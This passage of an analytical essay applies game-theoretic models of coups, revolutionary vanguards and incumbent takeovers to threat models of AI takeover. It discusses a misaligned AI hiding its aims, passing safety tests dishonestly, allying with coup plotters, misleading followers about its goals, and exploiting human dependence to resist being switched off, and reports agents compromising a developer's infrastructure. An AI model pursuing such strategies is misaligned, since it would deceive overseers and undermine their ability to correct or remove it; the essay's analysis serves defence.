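Secret loyalties might also be easy to find. The AI systems trained to deceive so far were basic, and inspectors with access to the training data might be able to spot more sophisticated ones. Davidson and colleagues accept this possibility but worry that inspectors would have weaker AI than the company they were inspecting, or too little access. They also acknowledge evidence against AI development becoming more concentrated. In one dataset, the developers with the highest training costs included only four groups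 before 2020 and more than twenty afterwards. Davidson and colleagues still think rising costs and faster research are more likely to reduce the number of leading developers.

### An AI behind an ambitious human

A misaligned AI could exploit these opportunities by helping someone else. In an online discussion of the report, Davidson called divide-and-rule a classic strategy for an AI takeover. The AI offers ambitious people ways to increase their power, and its influence grows with theirs. Davidson thinks this would be harder in a society with good safeguards against people seizing power illegitimately.

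A human partner could supply what the AI lacks, such as rank, legal authority and people used to obeying him. The ten commanders would think they were joining a general's coup, so they could again hope for promotion, and a 57 per cent chance of success would be enough. If they discovered that the AI would end up in charge, they would have the same reason to stay loyal as before. The alliance therefore works best if the AI hides its real aims from the general's supporters, and probably from the general too. As Davidson and colleagues point out, people are less likely to attempt a coup with an AI that is obviously misaligned.

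The partner might help the AI hide. To prepare a coup, he could train it to conceal his intentions and pass safety tests dishonestly. He might put it into the army without normal checks, or follow its plans without fully understanding them. He would then depend on a system he had trained to deceive inspectors, and he couldn't ask many people to watch it because most would oppose the coup.

If the coup succeeded, it might be unclear whether the AI or the new ruler held power. A misaligned AI could leave the ruler in office while he was useful, for instance in dealing with other governments, and remove him later. Each partner would have to decide whether to believe the other's promises, which is the same problem that Myerson's captains face.

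Some people argue that a human coup might prevent an AI takeover by ending the race between developers, and that human rule, however bad, would be less bad than rule by an AI. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all of the future's value and a human takeover would destroy a tenth of it. If the chance of an AI takeover without a coup is 20 per cent, a coup that eliminated that chance would halve the expected loss, from 20 to 10 per cent. But if the chance of an AI takeover after the coup were still above about 11 per cent, the expected loss would be higher than without the coup.

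It could easily remain that high. A coup in one country wouldn't necessarily end competition with others, and the preparations could make the AI more dangerous. But an AI that had seized a country and then handed it to its human partner would have given some evidence that it was doing what he wanted. The figure of one tenth is also disputed, and Davidson has argued that rule by one person might be worse than rule by an AI.

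Many defences would help against both dangers. Davidson and colleagues recommend inspecting AI systems for hidden loyalties, telling outsiders what the systems can do, and ensuring that no single person directs enough military AI to stage a coup. They also want armies to buy AI from several independent suppliers, which resembles the traditional coup-proofing practice of maintaining rival forces.

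Suppose each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of selling compromised systems. If one supplier provides all ten units, the chance that a coup can succeed is 5 per cent. If five suppliers provide two units each, a coup needs at least three of them to be compromised, and the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent, assuming their faults are independent. If all five built their products on the same model, the chance could be close to 5 per cent again.

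A single national AI project might reduce the pressure to rush out unsafe systems, but it would also give a few people exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Leaders could also use the fear of a coup to justify putting their own allies in charge of AI companies.

### Chile in 1973

The coup against Salvador Allende shows why it matters whether an AI plots a coup itself or partners with human plotters. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* compares the coup to a sudden AI takeover, stressing how quickly a group that had coordinated in secret overthrew an established democracy. The paper acknowledges that humans carried out the whole coup, but suggests that an AI could orchestrate something similar from a distance.

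Earlier that year, on 29 June, a tank regiment had attacked the presidential palace, but the army's commander, Carlos Prats, stayed loyal and put down the revolt within hours. Prats resigned in August after losing the support of his generals, and Allende replaced him with Augusto Pinochet. On 11 September, the leaders of the army, navy, air force and national police acted together and overthrew Allende in a day. Both attempts fit the general pattern that coups led by top officers are more likely to succeed. The June attempt also gave the government clear warning, whereas the paper is concerned with an AI takeover that might give almost none.

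Allende's promotion of Pinochet, a general he wrongly believed to be loyal, is a closer parallel, because a government might likewise deploy an AI system with a secret loyalty. But the promotion gave Pinochet command of the army. An AI that sent messages from a distance would still need commanders to act on them, which would make it a partner in a human coup.

Popular support for Allende was also more limited than the paper's comparison implies. His opponents won a majority of the vote in March 1973, and officers had seen from strikes and protests that many Chileans would welcome his removal. An AI would probably not have such support for its own takeover, but a human partner might.

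The Chilean military's control was not permanent. In October 1988, Pinochet lost a referendum on whether he should stay in power. Before the government admitted defeat, the head of the air force, Fernando Matthei, told reporters that the opposition had won. His statement made it much harder for Pinochet to ignore the result, because every other officer now knew that the junta was divided. If Pinochet's forces had consisted of AI systems loyal only to him, he would not have needed Matthei's support.

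## Leading a revolt as a vanguard

Many people who want their government gone won't act until somebody else has. A vanguard is a small organised group that moves first and tries to bring a larger population with it. Lenin thought a revolution needed a vanguard of professional revolutionaries trained to organise people and evade the police. Coup plotters look for support among officers, but a vanguard mostly needs support from people without rank or weapons, who may doubt that a revolution would improve their lives.

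### Moving first on uncertain information

Shadmehr and Bernhardt, in *Vanguards in Revolution*, model a vanguard and a single citizen who represents everyone else. Neither knows how good life would be after a revolution, a value called θ, but each has some private information about it. The vanguard decides whether to revolt. The citizen sees the vanguard's choice and then decides whether to join. The revolution succeeds only if both act, and the government punishes a vanguard that revolts alone.

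After a successful revolution, the citizen receives θ and the vanguard receives θ + z, where z measures how radical the vanguard is. For example, Khomeini's followers valued an Islamic republic more than many of the Iranians who supported them in 1979 did.

The citizen joins if

expected θ, given his own information and the fact that the vanguard revolted ≥ w,

where w is what he gets by refusing. The vanguard revolts if

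q × (expected θ if the citizen joins + z) + (1 − q) × l ≥ h,

where q is the chance that he joins, l is its payoff from revolting alone and h is its payoff from staying quiet.

If the vanguard and the citizen decided at the same time, there would always be an equilibrium in which neither acted, because each would fear being alone. A vanguard that goes first removes this fear for the citizen. He can also infer good news about θ from a cautious vanguard's revolt, because it revolts only when it has such news. A radical vanguard would revolt even on bad news, so its revolt is less persuasive.

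For example, suppose θ is the sum of two numbers, one known only to the vanguard and the other only to the citizen. Each number is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 10, whereas in the paper the two sides' information is correlated. The citizen gets 8 by refusing. The vanguard gets 0 by staying quiet and −3 by revolting alone.

| Vanguard's radicalism (z) | How often it revolts | How often the citizen joins a revolt | Chance of a successful revolution |
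|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| 10 | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| 28 | 100% | 10% | 10% |

When z is 2, the vanguard revolts if its number is above −2. Its number averages 4 when it revolts, so the citizen joins if his own is at least 4. When z is 28, the vanguard always revolts, so the citizen learns nothing from the revolt and joins only if his own number is at least 8.

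### Why a government may prefer a radical opponent

The government in this example is in most danger when z is 2. It is safer facing a very conservative opponent, which rarely revolts, or an extremely radical one, which rarely finds followers.

Punishment can have a similar effect. With z at 2, raising the penalty for revolting alone from 0 to 3 increases the chance of a successful revolution from 10 to 18 per cent, because the vanguard revolts less often, and its revolts are more convincing. The chance doesn't fall back to 10 per cent until the penalty reaches 13. A government that can't punish failed leaders severely may therefore do better not to punish them at all.

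Shadmehr and Bernhardt connect these results with a newspaper report that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, secretly cooperated with al-Qaeda while fighting it. They also mention the Shah of Iran, who briefly detained Khomeini in the early 1960s and then exiled him. Both rulers may have had other reasons. Neither case is encouraging, since Khomeini's movement later overthrew the Shah, and a group that had once been al-Qaeda's Syrian affiliate led the offensive that removed Assad in 2024.

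Citizens can also influence how radical their leaders are by choosing which groups to support early on. Suppose the citizen still gets 8 by refusing to join a revolt, and ordinary life is also worth 8 to him. He would like a vanguard that revolts about 40 per cent of the time, because its caution gives him useful information. As ordinary life gets worse, he wants it to revolt more often, up to 70 per cent of the time. But once ordinary life is worth less than about 6.9, his preference jumps to a vanguard that always revolts. Shadmehr and Bernhardt suggest that a jump like this helps explain why Khomeini gained support so quickly from more cautious opposition groups just before the revolution.

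### Why a vanguard limits its coercion

Some rebels burn villages that refuse to help them. In the model, a vanguard can punish a citizen who doesn't join, but it doesn't want to punish him too harshly, because his refusal may mean he knows the revolution would turn out badly, perhaps even for its leaders. Many of the Jacobins who led the French Revolution were killed during it.

The best punishment for the vanguard is

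c = w − l + z,

or zero if this is negative. With z at 2, it is 8 + 3 + 2, or 13. The citizen then joins if he expects θ to be at least −5. The vanguard would make the same choice in his place, because a revolution with θ at −5 gives it −3, exactly what it gets from revolting alone. A harsher threat would make him join revolutions that the vanguard itself would rather lose.

Vanguards use more coercion when they are more radical or believe that citizens underestimate how much vanguards know. Shadmehr and Bernhardt think this belief may explain the harshness of the Bolsheviks and of clandestine groups whose members mostly talk to one another. A citizen can even benefit from some coercion, because a vanguard that expects support is more willing to start a revolution the citizen also wants.

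### Leaders who emerge from the crowd

Shadmehr and Bernhardt also consider a revolution without professional leaders, in which two identical citizens can each revolt immediately or wait to see what the other does. Each would prefer that the other take the risk of leading, so each leads only with very good news about θ. Seeing one citizen lead therefore makes the other more willing to follow.

Suppose a citizen now gets 0 by refusing, a lone rebel still gets −3, and everyone is equally radical. A professional vanguard revolts 58 per cent of the time, and the citizen joins 71 per cent of its revolts. Without a professional vanguard, each citizen leads only 35 per cent of the time, but the other joins 82 per cent of those revolts. Because either citizen can lead, the overall chance of a successful revolution is 46 per cent, compared with 41 per cent with a professional vanguard.

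Professionals can do better when the punishment for leading a failed revolt is small and life under the government is bad. They may also be the only leaders who last long enough for others to follow them. Lenin argued that the Tsar's police caught amateur organisers before their strikes could spread, so only a small, secretive organisation could survive.

### Violence as a measure of discontent

People who dislike a government often don't know how many others do. Kuran (1989) points out that the Iranian Revolution surprised the CIA, the KGB and even Khomeini. A vanguard can try to reveal this hidden discontent by carrying out attacks that would be impossible without the surrounding population's help.

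Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs*, gives a model of this. (This is Ethan Bueno de Mesquita. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita developed selectorate theory.) A citizen joins if

chance of success × γ × his gain from the government's fall ≥ his cost of joining,

where γ is the share of the gain that only participants receive, such as status afterwards. If his gain is 10, γ is one half and joining costs 2, he joins when he thinks the chance of success is at least 40 per cent.

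The amount of violence equals the vanguard's effort plus the population's discontent, plus luck. Suppose people expect an effort of 3 and estimate discontent at 5, so they expect violence of 8. If they then see violence of 11, subtracting the expected effort gives a new estimate of 8 for discontent. A citizen who gives equal weight to this and his earlier estimate now puts discontent at 6.5, so he expects more people to join. If the violence had been 5, he would have lowered his estimate to 3.5.

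On average, the vanguard gains nothing from this violence. Citizens know how much effort to expect, so the violence is as likely to disappoint them as to impress them. But the vanguard can't stop, because citizens would then mistake its lack of effort for a lack of discontent.

The model also has an equilibrium in which nobody joins because nobody expects anyone else to. Violence is useless in that equilibrium, so the vanguard makes as little effort as possible. Active vanguards therefore appear in societies where people were already prepared to revolt, and a link between vanguards and revolutions doesn't prove that the vanguards caused them. Russia had large uprisings in 1905 and 1917. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that the people were willing to revolt both times, and that the second uprising succeeded because the First World War had weakened the state.

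### Matching rewards to effort

A leader also has to decide how much to ask of each follower. In December 1776, many of George Washington's soldiers were about to go home because their enlistments were ending. He asked them to stay another month for the sake of their country and families, and many agreed. He had also offered a ten-dollar bounty, which may have helped.

Morris and Shadmehr (2019), in *Inspiring Regime Change*, study rewards such as pride in having helped to make history. These cost the leader nothing, but his charisma limits how large they can be, and followers enjoy them only if the movement wins. A citizen who thinks the chance of victory is p chooses the effort e that gives him the largest value of

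p × B(e) − C(e),

where B(e) is the reward for that effort and C(e) is its cost.

Suppose the largest reward a leader can offer is worth 10 units of effort. If the leader offers all of it for 5 units, everyone who thinks the chance of victory is at least 50 per cent joins. Morris and Shadmehr show that when a movement is just strong enough to win, people's estimates of its chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. Half of them therefore join, and the average effort across the population is 2.5. If the leader asked for 2 units, 80 per cent would join, but the average effort would be only 1.6. Asking for 8 would also give 1.6, because only 20 per cent would join.

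If each extra bit of effort is harder to give than the last, the leader does better to offer smaller rewards for smaller contributions. People who think victory is at least 50 per cent likely then become full-time revolutionaries and receive the largest reward. Others contribute part-time, and the most pessimistic may stay at home. The full-time group resembles Lenin's vanguard, although nobody in the model starts with special skills.

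Differences between citizens make this kind of revolution harder. Suppose half of them value the largest reward at 15 and the other half at 5, instead of all valuing it at 10. The leader can ask for little and get less effort than the first half would give, or ask for a lot and lose the second half. The highest average effort he can get falls from 2.5 to about 1.9. Divisions in the population therefore help the government when the leader relies on one message for everyone.

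### Lenin, the Tsar and a promise to redistribute

An insurgent can instead use divisions by promising some people the income of others. John Roemer modelled this in 1985 as a game between Lenin and the Tsar, which Yildirim (2012), in *Game Theoretical Models of Revolution and Democratization*, explains in detail. The Tsar moves first and announces what he will take from each person who joins a failed revolution, up to that person's entire income. Lenin then proposes a new distribution of the country's income. A person joins if

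P × promised income + (1 − P) × (present income − penalty) > present income,

where P is the coalition's chance of victory. Lenin can make a good enough offer to every member of a coalition if

P × income of everyone outside it > (1 − P) × total penalties on its members.

Suppose a country has a poor class earning 20, a middle class earning 30 and a rich class earning 50. The Tsar threatens to take everything from failed rebels.

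| Coalition | Chance of victory | Expected gain from outsiders | Expected penalties | Can Lenin organise it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 30% | 24 | 14 | Yes |
| Poor and middle | 50% | 25 | 25 | No |
| Everyone | 90% | 0 | 10 | No |

Adding the middle class makes victory more likely but leaves less income to take from outsiders. If everyone joined, there would be nobody left to take from. Lenin therefore needs a divided society, unlike a leader who tries to inspire everyone with the same reward. The Tsar's penalties work by keeping the coalition small. If he halved them, the poor and middle classes would face expected penalties of only 12.5, so both would join the revolt, and it would succeed half the time.

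The Tsar in the example threatens everyone with the loss of all their income because he loses nothing by doing so. Roemer also considers penalties that make rebels fight harder. In that case, threatening everyone this severely is never the Tsar's best choice, because he can safely reduce the threat against the rich, who would gain little from a revolution anyway. In the example, he could lower their penalty from 50 to 10 without making any stronger coalition possible, and the rebels would have less to be angry about.

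When penalties don't affect how hard people fight, Lenin's best coalition consists of the poorest people, and he can win them over by taking only from the rich. Roemer concludes that neither Lenin nor the Tsar needs an ideology to behave as he does. Lenin may promise redistribution simply because it gives him the best chance of victory.

Unlike most insurgents, Lenin can overcome the free-rider problem through charisma and make promises that everyone believes. Suppose instead that the poor thought he might betray them and leave them with nothing. Even if he promised them the country's entire income of 100, they would join only if they thought he was more than 67 per cent likely to keep his word.

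A generous promise may not win people's support even if they believe it. *A Theory of Non-Democratic Redistribution and Public Good Provision* (Persico 2023) models two politicians competing for the support of citizens, who risk retaliation if they back the loser. Citizens support the politician they expect to win rather than the one who promises them most. Lenin would then also have to look like the winner, as coup plotters do.

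### An AI that people know is misaligned

In these economists' work, which is not about AI, followers of a revolution gain something from its victory, even if only pride. If people knew that an AI was misaligned and wanted lasting control, most would expect to lose from its victory. Roemer's coalition would not form because nobody would believe the AI's promises, and few people would be proud to have helped it.

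The AI's decision to revolt could even discourage people from joining. In the first example, suppose a vanguard revolts only when its number is above 0. The citizen infers that its number is 5 on average, so he joins 35 per cent of the time. If an AI wanted the opposite of what he did and revolted only when its number was below 0, he would infer an average of −5 and never join.

Governments would have the same reason to prefer an openly hostile AI to a more moderate one only if the AI needed followers, and it might be able to replace many of them with copies. Suppose an AI had some chance of winning alone, and neither side changed its behaviour as a result. The vanguard with a z of 28 revolts alone 90 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for the one with a z of 2. If a lone revolt had more than about a 17 per cent chance of success, the more radical vanguard would be more dangerous.

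Threats could still work because people don't have to like or trust someone to fear them. The AI would also lack a vanguard's reason for restraint. Shadmehr and Bernhardt's vanguard listens to the citizen's doubts because a bad revolution would hurt both of them. An AI that didn't care about human welfare would want people to obey regardless of what they knew. But, as with its first recruits, it might have no way to punish people who refused.

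Some people might support an AI they knew was misaligned if their lives were bad enough, so the sudden switch to a radical vanguard could still happen, but would be less likely. The citizen in the model can let the vanguard revolt and then refuse to follow it, but he would lose that option if an AI could win without him.

### An AI whose aims people misread

Followers act on what they believe, so almost everything that helps a vanguard in these models could also help an AI that people wrongly thought was on their side. The AI could assemble a coalition as Lenin does, and inspire people with the prospect of a victory they would later regret.

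Such an AI could do better than any honest vanguard. Suppose its z is 28 but people think it is 2. It revolts every time, but the citizen thinks a moderate vanguard chose each revolt, so he joins 30 per cent of the time. The chance of success is therefore 30 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if he knew the AI's true z and 18 per cent for a vanguard whose z really was 2. If people thought the AI's z was −8, the chance would be 50 per cent.

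The finding that violence brings a vanguard no gain on average would also fail, because it depends on people knowing how much effort to expect. If they expect 3 but the AI makes an effort of 6, a citizen who gives equal weight to the violence and his earlier estimate will overestimate discontent by 1.5 on average.

People might notice, though perhaps slowly, that a supposedly moderate group revolted at every opportunity. If they began 90 per cent sure that its z was 2, with the other 10 per cent on 28, they would still be 66 per cent sure it was 2 after three revolts. Because a takeover only has to succeed once, defenders would benefit greatly from exposing the AI's aims before the first attempt. Although the AI wouldn't care about people's doubts, it would have to limit its coercion, because harsh threats could reveal how radical it was.

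### An AI that leads people on a grievance of their own

People might follow an AI without thinking well of it, because they already wanted to remove a corrupt government or an abusive employer. They might not even know that an AI was helping to organise them. θ is then the real benefit they expect from success, and they don't need to trust the AI to reward them. The results on followers, violence and effort would mostly apply until the government fell. Roemer's results would apply if people trusted a human leader to carry out the redistribution.

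But the AI wouldn't necessarily gain power from the revolt. A successful crowd might install new human rulers who were just as determined to control AI systems. The AI would gain only if the revolt weakened the defenders for long enough for it to take advantage, or if it already had influence over the new rulers. People who try to use a stronger ally for their own purposes also risk the fate of Iran's Marxists, who helped overthrow the Shah and were then crushed by Khomeini's government. Followers who understood this danger would be harder to recruit, since fear of an AI takeover can keep people loyal even to a bad ruler.

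An AI would also find it hard to create a revolt where people weren't ready for one. Bueno de Mesquita's vanguards are active where a revolution is already possible, and an AI would have the same reason to choose such places. Evidence that an AI had joined a protest would therefore not show that it had caused the protest. A government that assumed otherwise might punish people with genuine complaints, giving them another reason to revolt.

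Even suspicion of an AI's involvement could make it harder for people to judge one another's discontent. Bueno de Mesquita notes that public activities other than violence can reveal discontent. But people would give such activity less weight if they thought an AI might be producing much of it, just as officers would if they suspected that a protest was fake. Suppose this uncertainty reduced the weight from a half to a tenth. Activity 3 units above expectations would then raise a citizen's estimate of discontent by only 0.3 instead of 1.5. This would weaken an AI's attempt to start a revolt, but it would also weaken protest movements that had nothing to do with AI.

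Defenders can deal with a grievance without knowing whether an AI is involved. In Roemer's game, if the three classes each earned about 33 instead of 20, 30 and 50, one class acting alone could expect to gain 20 from a revolution but lose about 23 in penalties. Two classes together would do even worse, so Lenin couldn't organise anybody.

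## When an AI already holds delegated power

Rebels, coup plotters and vanguards have to win power that somebody else holds, but an elected president who abolishes elections already has power because voters gave it to him. An AI to which people had already delegated power would be in a similar position. It would start closer to office than an ordinary insurgent does, so models of entrenched rulers might fit it better.

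### How elected leaders end democracies

Democracies usually break down through a coup or what Svolik (2014), in *Which Democracies Will Last?*, calls an incumbent takeover. In an incumbent takeover, an elected leader undermines democracy, most often by abolishing or manipulating elections. Vladimir Putin's Russia and Hugo Chávez's Venezuela are recent examples.

*The hunt for stable democracy* (Svolik, 2014), a summary of this work, counts 90 democratic breakdowns between 1789 and 2008, of which 55 were coups and 27 were incumbent takeovers. Since the Cold War, takeovers have become more common relative to coups. *Polarization versus Democracy* (Svolik, 2019) counts a breakdown when Freedom House, which rates countries' political freedom, downgraded a country. It finds 88 incumbent takeovers and 46 coups between 1973 and 2018, with takeovers making up four in every five breakdowns since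 the 2000s. The two counts use different definitions, so they aren't directly comparable, but the second alone shows the shift toward takeovers.

Democracies become safer from coups as they age. Svolik estimates that the yearly risk falls from 1 in 33 to 1 in 200 after about two decades. Over 20 years, the first rate implies a 46 per cent chance of a coup and the second about 10 per cent. He finds no such decline in the risk of an incumbent takeover.

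Incumbent takeovers are hard to stop partly because they are gradual and mostly legal. Suppose a president's supporters would lose 4 if the opposition governed. He takes control of the courts, then the broadcasters and then the election commission, and his supporters lose 3 at each step. They tolerate each one because they would lose 4 by removing him, and removing him wouldn't undo the earlier steps. They end up losing 9, and would have removed him at the first step had they expected all three. Haggard and Kaufman argue in *Backsliding* that taking small steps also divides the opposition and keeps it off balance. Some opponents might want to resist at once, while others wait for a clearer violation.

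Svolik tested how much voters will give up for democracy by asking people in Turkey, Venezuela and the United States to choose between hypothetical candidates. Supporting an undemocratic measure reduced a candidate's share of the vote by up to 35 per cent. The penalty was smaller when the candidates' parties or policies were further apart, as one would expect if people keep a bad ruler because they fear his rivals.

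Like a president, an AI with delegated power could keep its position by default and extend it in steps that people approve one at a time. But a company can switch off its own AI at any moment, whereas a president has a legal right to stay until the next election. People may also delegate power to thousands of separate AI systems rather than to one person with one set of ambitions.

### Losing control when nobody seizes it

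*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humans could permanently lose control even if no AI tried to take it. Governments now need citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, which has given even autocrats a reason to provide schools and some rights. Companies need workers and customers. If AI systems did most of the work, governments could live off taxes on AI profits, and people would have less money to spend. Citizens could still vote, strike and boycott, but governments and companies would have less reason to respond.

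Competition could bring this about even if most people disliked it. Suppose two rival companies earn 8 each if both leave important decisions to humans, and 5 each if both hand them to AI systems. If only one hands them over, it earns 10 and its rival earns 2. Each company does better by delegating, whatever the other does. Governments could try to restrain the companies, but Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion.

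Taxes on AI profits would resemble the resource rents in the kleptocracy model, because a ruler would receive them whether or not his subjects worked. Large rents strengthen a ruler when his subjects are impatient. Human rulers might therefore be the first to benefit.

Divide-and-rule is hard to apply to gradual loss of control because nobody is doing the dividing. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classifies this process as unintentional and as the work of many agents. But the process would still help a misaligned AI that did want power, because people whose work nobody needed would have less to bargain with.

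The argument also depends on AI systems becoming better than people at almost everything. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while companies still needed human workers, people would keep much of their influence.

### Getting rich within the law

Matthew Barnett, a critic of Kokotajlo's essay on conquest, has described how AIs could gain power by trading. They could sell their labour, buy property, win prestige and get jobs as managers. Humans could retire in great wealth, but their influence would shrink as AIs came to run more of the economy. Barnett was replying to someone who thought AIs could credibly promise to reward their helpers, and he asked why, if so, they couldn't also trade peacefully with humans.

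Suppose AIs own 1 per cent of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 20 per cent a year while human wealth grows by 3 per cent. After about 30 years, AIs would own half of the world's wealth, although humans would be more than twice as rich. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They worry that it could become absolute if AIs outbid people for land and energy.

Another participant objected that an AI that wants a moderate share of power and one that wants everything would behave the same way while humans could still stop them. If people initially think that one in ten such AIs would eventually turn on them, years of honest trading shouldn't change that estimate, because both kinds would trade honestly. The same problem arose with the ally who cooperated at a strength of 5 and turned on the others at 8.

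AIs could follow this path only if the law gave them rights like those Salib and Goldstein propose, or if people were willing to hold property for them.

### Inside the companies that build AI

AI companies are among the first places where AI systems could acquire a lot of delegated power. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed this way first, and some may never be released. A system that secretly pursued its own goals could gain access and resources by helping with AI research, and outsiders might not know it existed.

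The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a scenario in which delegated power outlasts the authority behind it. A chief executive secretly makes his company's AI systems loyal to him. The government later sets up an oversight committee and takes away his special access, but the systems still serve him. The AI Futures Project points out that outsiders would see the same events if the systems were only pretending to serve him. The scenario assumes that one company is far ahead, since close rivals would make such a takeover much harder. The project also thinks a sufficiently concerned government could prevent it.

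In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI research its model Claude was doing. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude either leads or collaborates closely with people in more than 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic found no area in which Claude works with full autonomy, which would include identifying a problem and deploying the solution without human involvement.

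Anthropic designed this measure itself and compiled it from internal records, such as Slack messages. This calls for caution, because when METR (2026) reviewed an earlier self-assessment, Anthropic's February risk report, it found that a survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and wording. METR also thought that Anthropic had neglected the danger of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which should make such claims easier to check.

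OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which the company delegates a lot of work to agents but much less authority. By mid-August, the company's research staff were using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work. But people still set the priorities and decided whether to deploy a system, and agents did very little high-level planning. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

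### Power that developers can take back

Delegated power is weaker than holding office if humans can withdraw it. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It paused reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. On 7 August it restricted its new Astra model because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

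The company did this without anyone else's agreement, so it still controlled its systems. But the July shutdown came a week after Hugging Face had shut out the last of the attacking agents. Developers can withdraw access only after they notice a problem. The agents were also trying to pass tests, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen if an AI expected a shutdown and had prepared for it.

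In the week after the August restrictions, the computing power that OpenAI allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59 per cent. Other models took up about 85 per cent of what Astra lost, so the total fell by only about 2 per cent. OpenAI could easily do without one model for a while, but the pause didn't test whether it could have done without AI agents altogether.

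Developers also watch their systems closely. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reached a human. These figures don't measure how many harmful actions the monitors missed. Because the monitoring is mostly automatic, its reliability also depends on the monitors not sharing the agents' faults.

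Finally, many separate systems hold this power, and they may have no common aim. A bank's AI has no obvious reason to help a ministry's AI take over. This is reassuring across different companies and models, but less so within one company, because the July agents cooperated readily and most were instances of the same model.

### How much of each advantage AI systems have

An AI would have revenue in the models' sense only if it could spend resources without approval and kept receiving them while people tried to remove it. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the company's prices. But researchers control that spending and can stop it, so it is more like an expense account than tax revenue.

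Selective punishment would require authority over particular people, such as the power to dismiss them, refuse them credit or order their arrest. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to delegate more decisions about hiring and suppliers, which would give AI systems some of this power. The Anthropic and OpenAI figures cover research and engineering, so they don't show whether AI systems have such power. The right to appeal to a human would weaken any threat. If an AI could refuse someone a loan worth 10 to him, but 80 per cent of appeals succeeded, his expected loss would be only 2.

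The status quo is the advantage AI systems are closest to having, because it can grow out of people's dependence on them without anyone deciding to grant it. Several OpenAI teams used to hold sessions to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance has fallen as agents have taken over this work, and one team has stopped holding the sessions. At Anthropic, Claude writes code so quickly that human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. People who stop practising a skill will find it harder to take the work back.

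Suppose a company thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that its AI system is misaligned, and that misalignment would cost it 500. It should withdraw the system if doing so costs less than 10. If the company comes to depend on the system and withdrawal costs 20, it will keep the system unless it thinks the chance of misalignment is above 4 per cent. If the company would also bear only a tenth of the harm, that threshold rises to 40 per cent.

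An AI could make the last counteroffer only if it learned that people planned to remove it and could respond before they acted. Anthropic's monitor can block an agent's action before it takes effect, which gives the defenders the last move. The order could reverse if managers used the AI to plan their decisions about it, or if it handled their messages about those decisions.

Believable promises of future favours are probably the furthest off. An AI would need control over jobs or contracts, and people would have to expect that control to last. If a system faces a 20 per cent chance of replacement each month, its promise of 1 a month, starting now, has an expected total value of only 5. The same promise from a ruler with a 1 per cent monthly risk of replacement is worth 100. People may trust a loan or a contract that an AI arranges for a bank, but they are trusting the bank. That trust will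 not help the AI if it intends to overthrow the institutions that make the bank keep its word.

### When the models of rulers begin to apply

Dividing opponents helps a ruler because they have to act together to remove him. An AI that its developer can switch off may not have that protection, because it could win over nine of its ten overseers and still lose its access if the tenth could withdraw it alone.

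The table adapts the kleptocracy example to measure the difference. It keeps the resource rents of 1 and the discount factor of 0.4 but changes the rule for removing the ruler. When the ruler is an AI, its income represents whatever it can divert to its own purposes.

| Who can remove the ruler | Ruler's income per period |
|---|---|
| Either group alone, at no cost | 0 |
| Either group alone, but each group then loses 0.25 per period | 0.50 |
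| Only both groups together, and he has no counteroffer | 0.75 |
| Only both groups together, and he has a counteroffer | 1.50 |

In the first case, the ruler has to leave each group with the 1.0 it would have under democracy. That adds up to everything the country can produce, so he can keep nothing. In the second, both groups depend on him for something worth 0.25, so he can keep that much from each. Dependence therefore gives an AI some freedom to misbehave even if one person can switch it off. Divide-and-rule becomes useful only in the last two cases, where no group can remove the ruler alone.

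The divide-and-rule models apply to an AI only while no single person or organisation can withdraw its power but enough of them together still can. If all humans acting together could no longer remove the AI, it would have completed its takeover and would have no need to keep them apart. It would be like Thompson's autocrat, whose subjects can neither punish it nor leave.

OpenAI's systems were below the lower limit in July 2026, since the company could restrict them by itself. An AI might cross that limit if many organisations ran copies of it and none could switch off the others' copies. Competition could have a similar effect, because a company that gave up AI alone would lose ground to its rivals. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has called for a verifiable way to slow or pause the most advanced AI development worldwide, which would help companies act together. But competition protects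 AI systems in general more than any one of them, because a company that distrusts its AI can buy another, unless every supplier's system has the same fault.

Defenders can make the lower limit harder to cross by requiring many people to agree before an AI gets power but letting any one overseer take it away. The AI would then have to win over every overseer to keep its access, so Dal Bó's cheap offer would fail, as it does under unanimity. But a careless or corrupt overseer could switch off a system people need, including one that protects them.

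An AI could also cross the limit in one institution long before another. A welfare ministry might be unable to pay pensions without a system that the army also uses but could replace in a day. The system would then benefit from the status quo in the ministry and be difficult to remove there. It would still be far from able to rule, because it would have no budget of its own, no power to punish anyone and no way to make a counteroffer.
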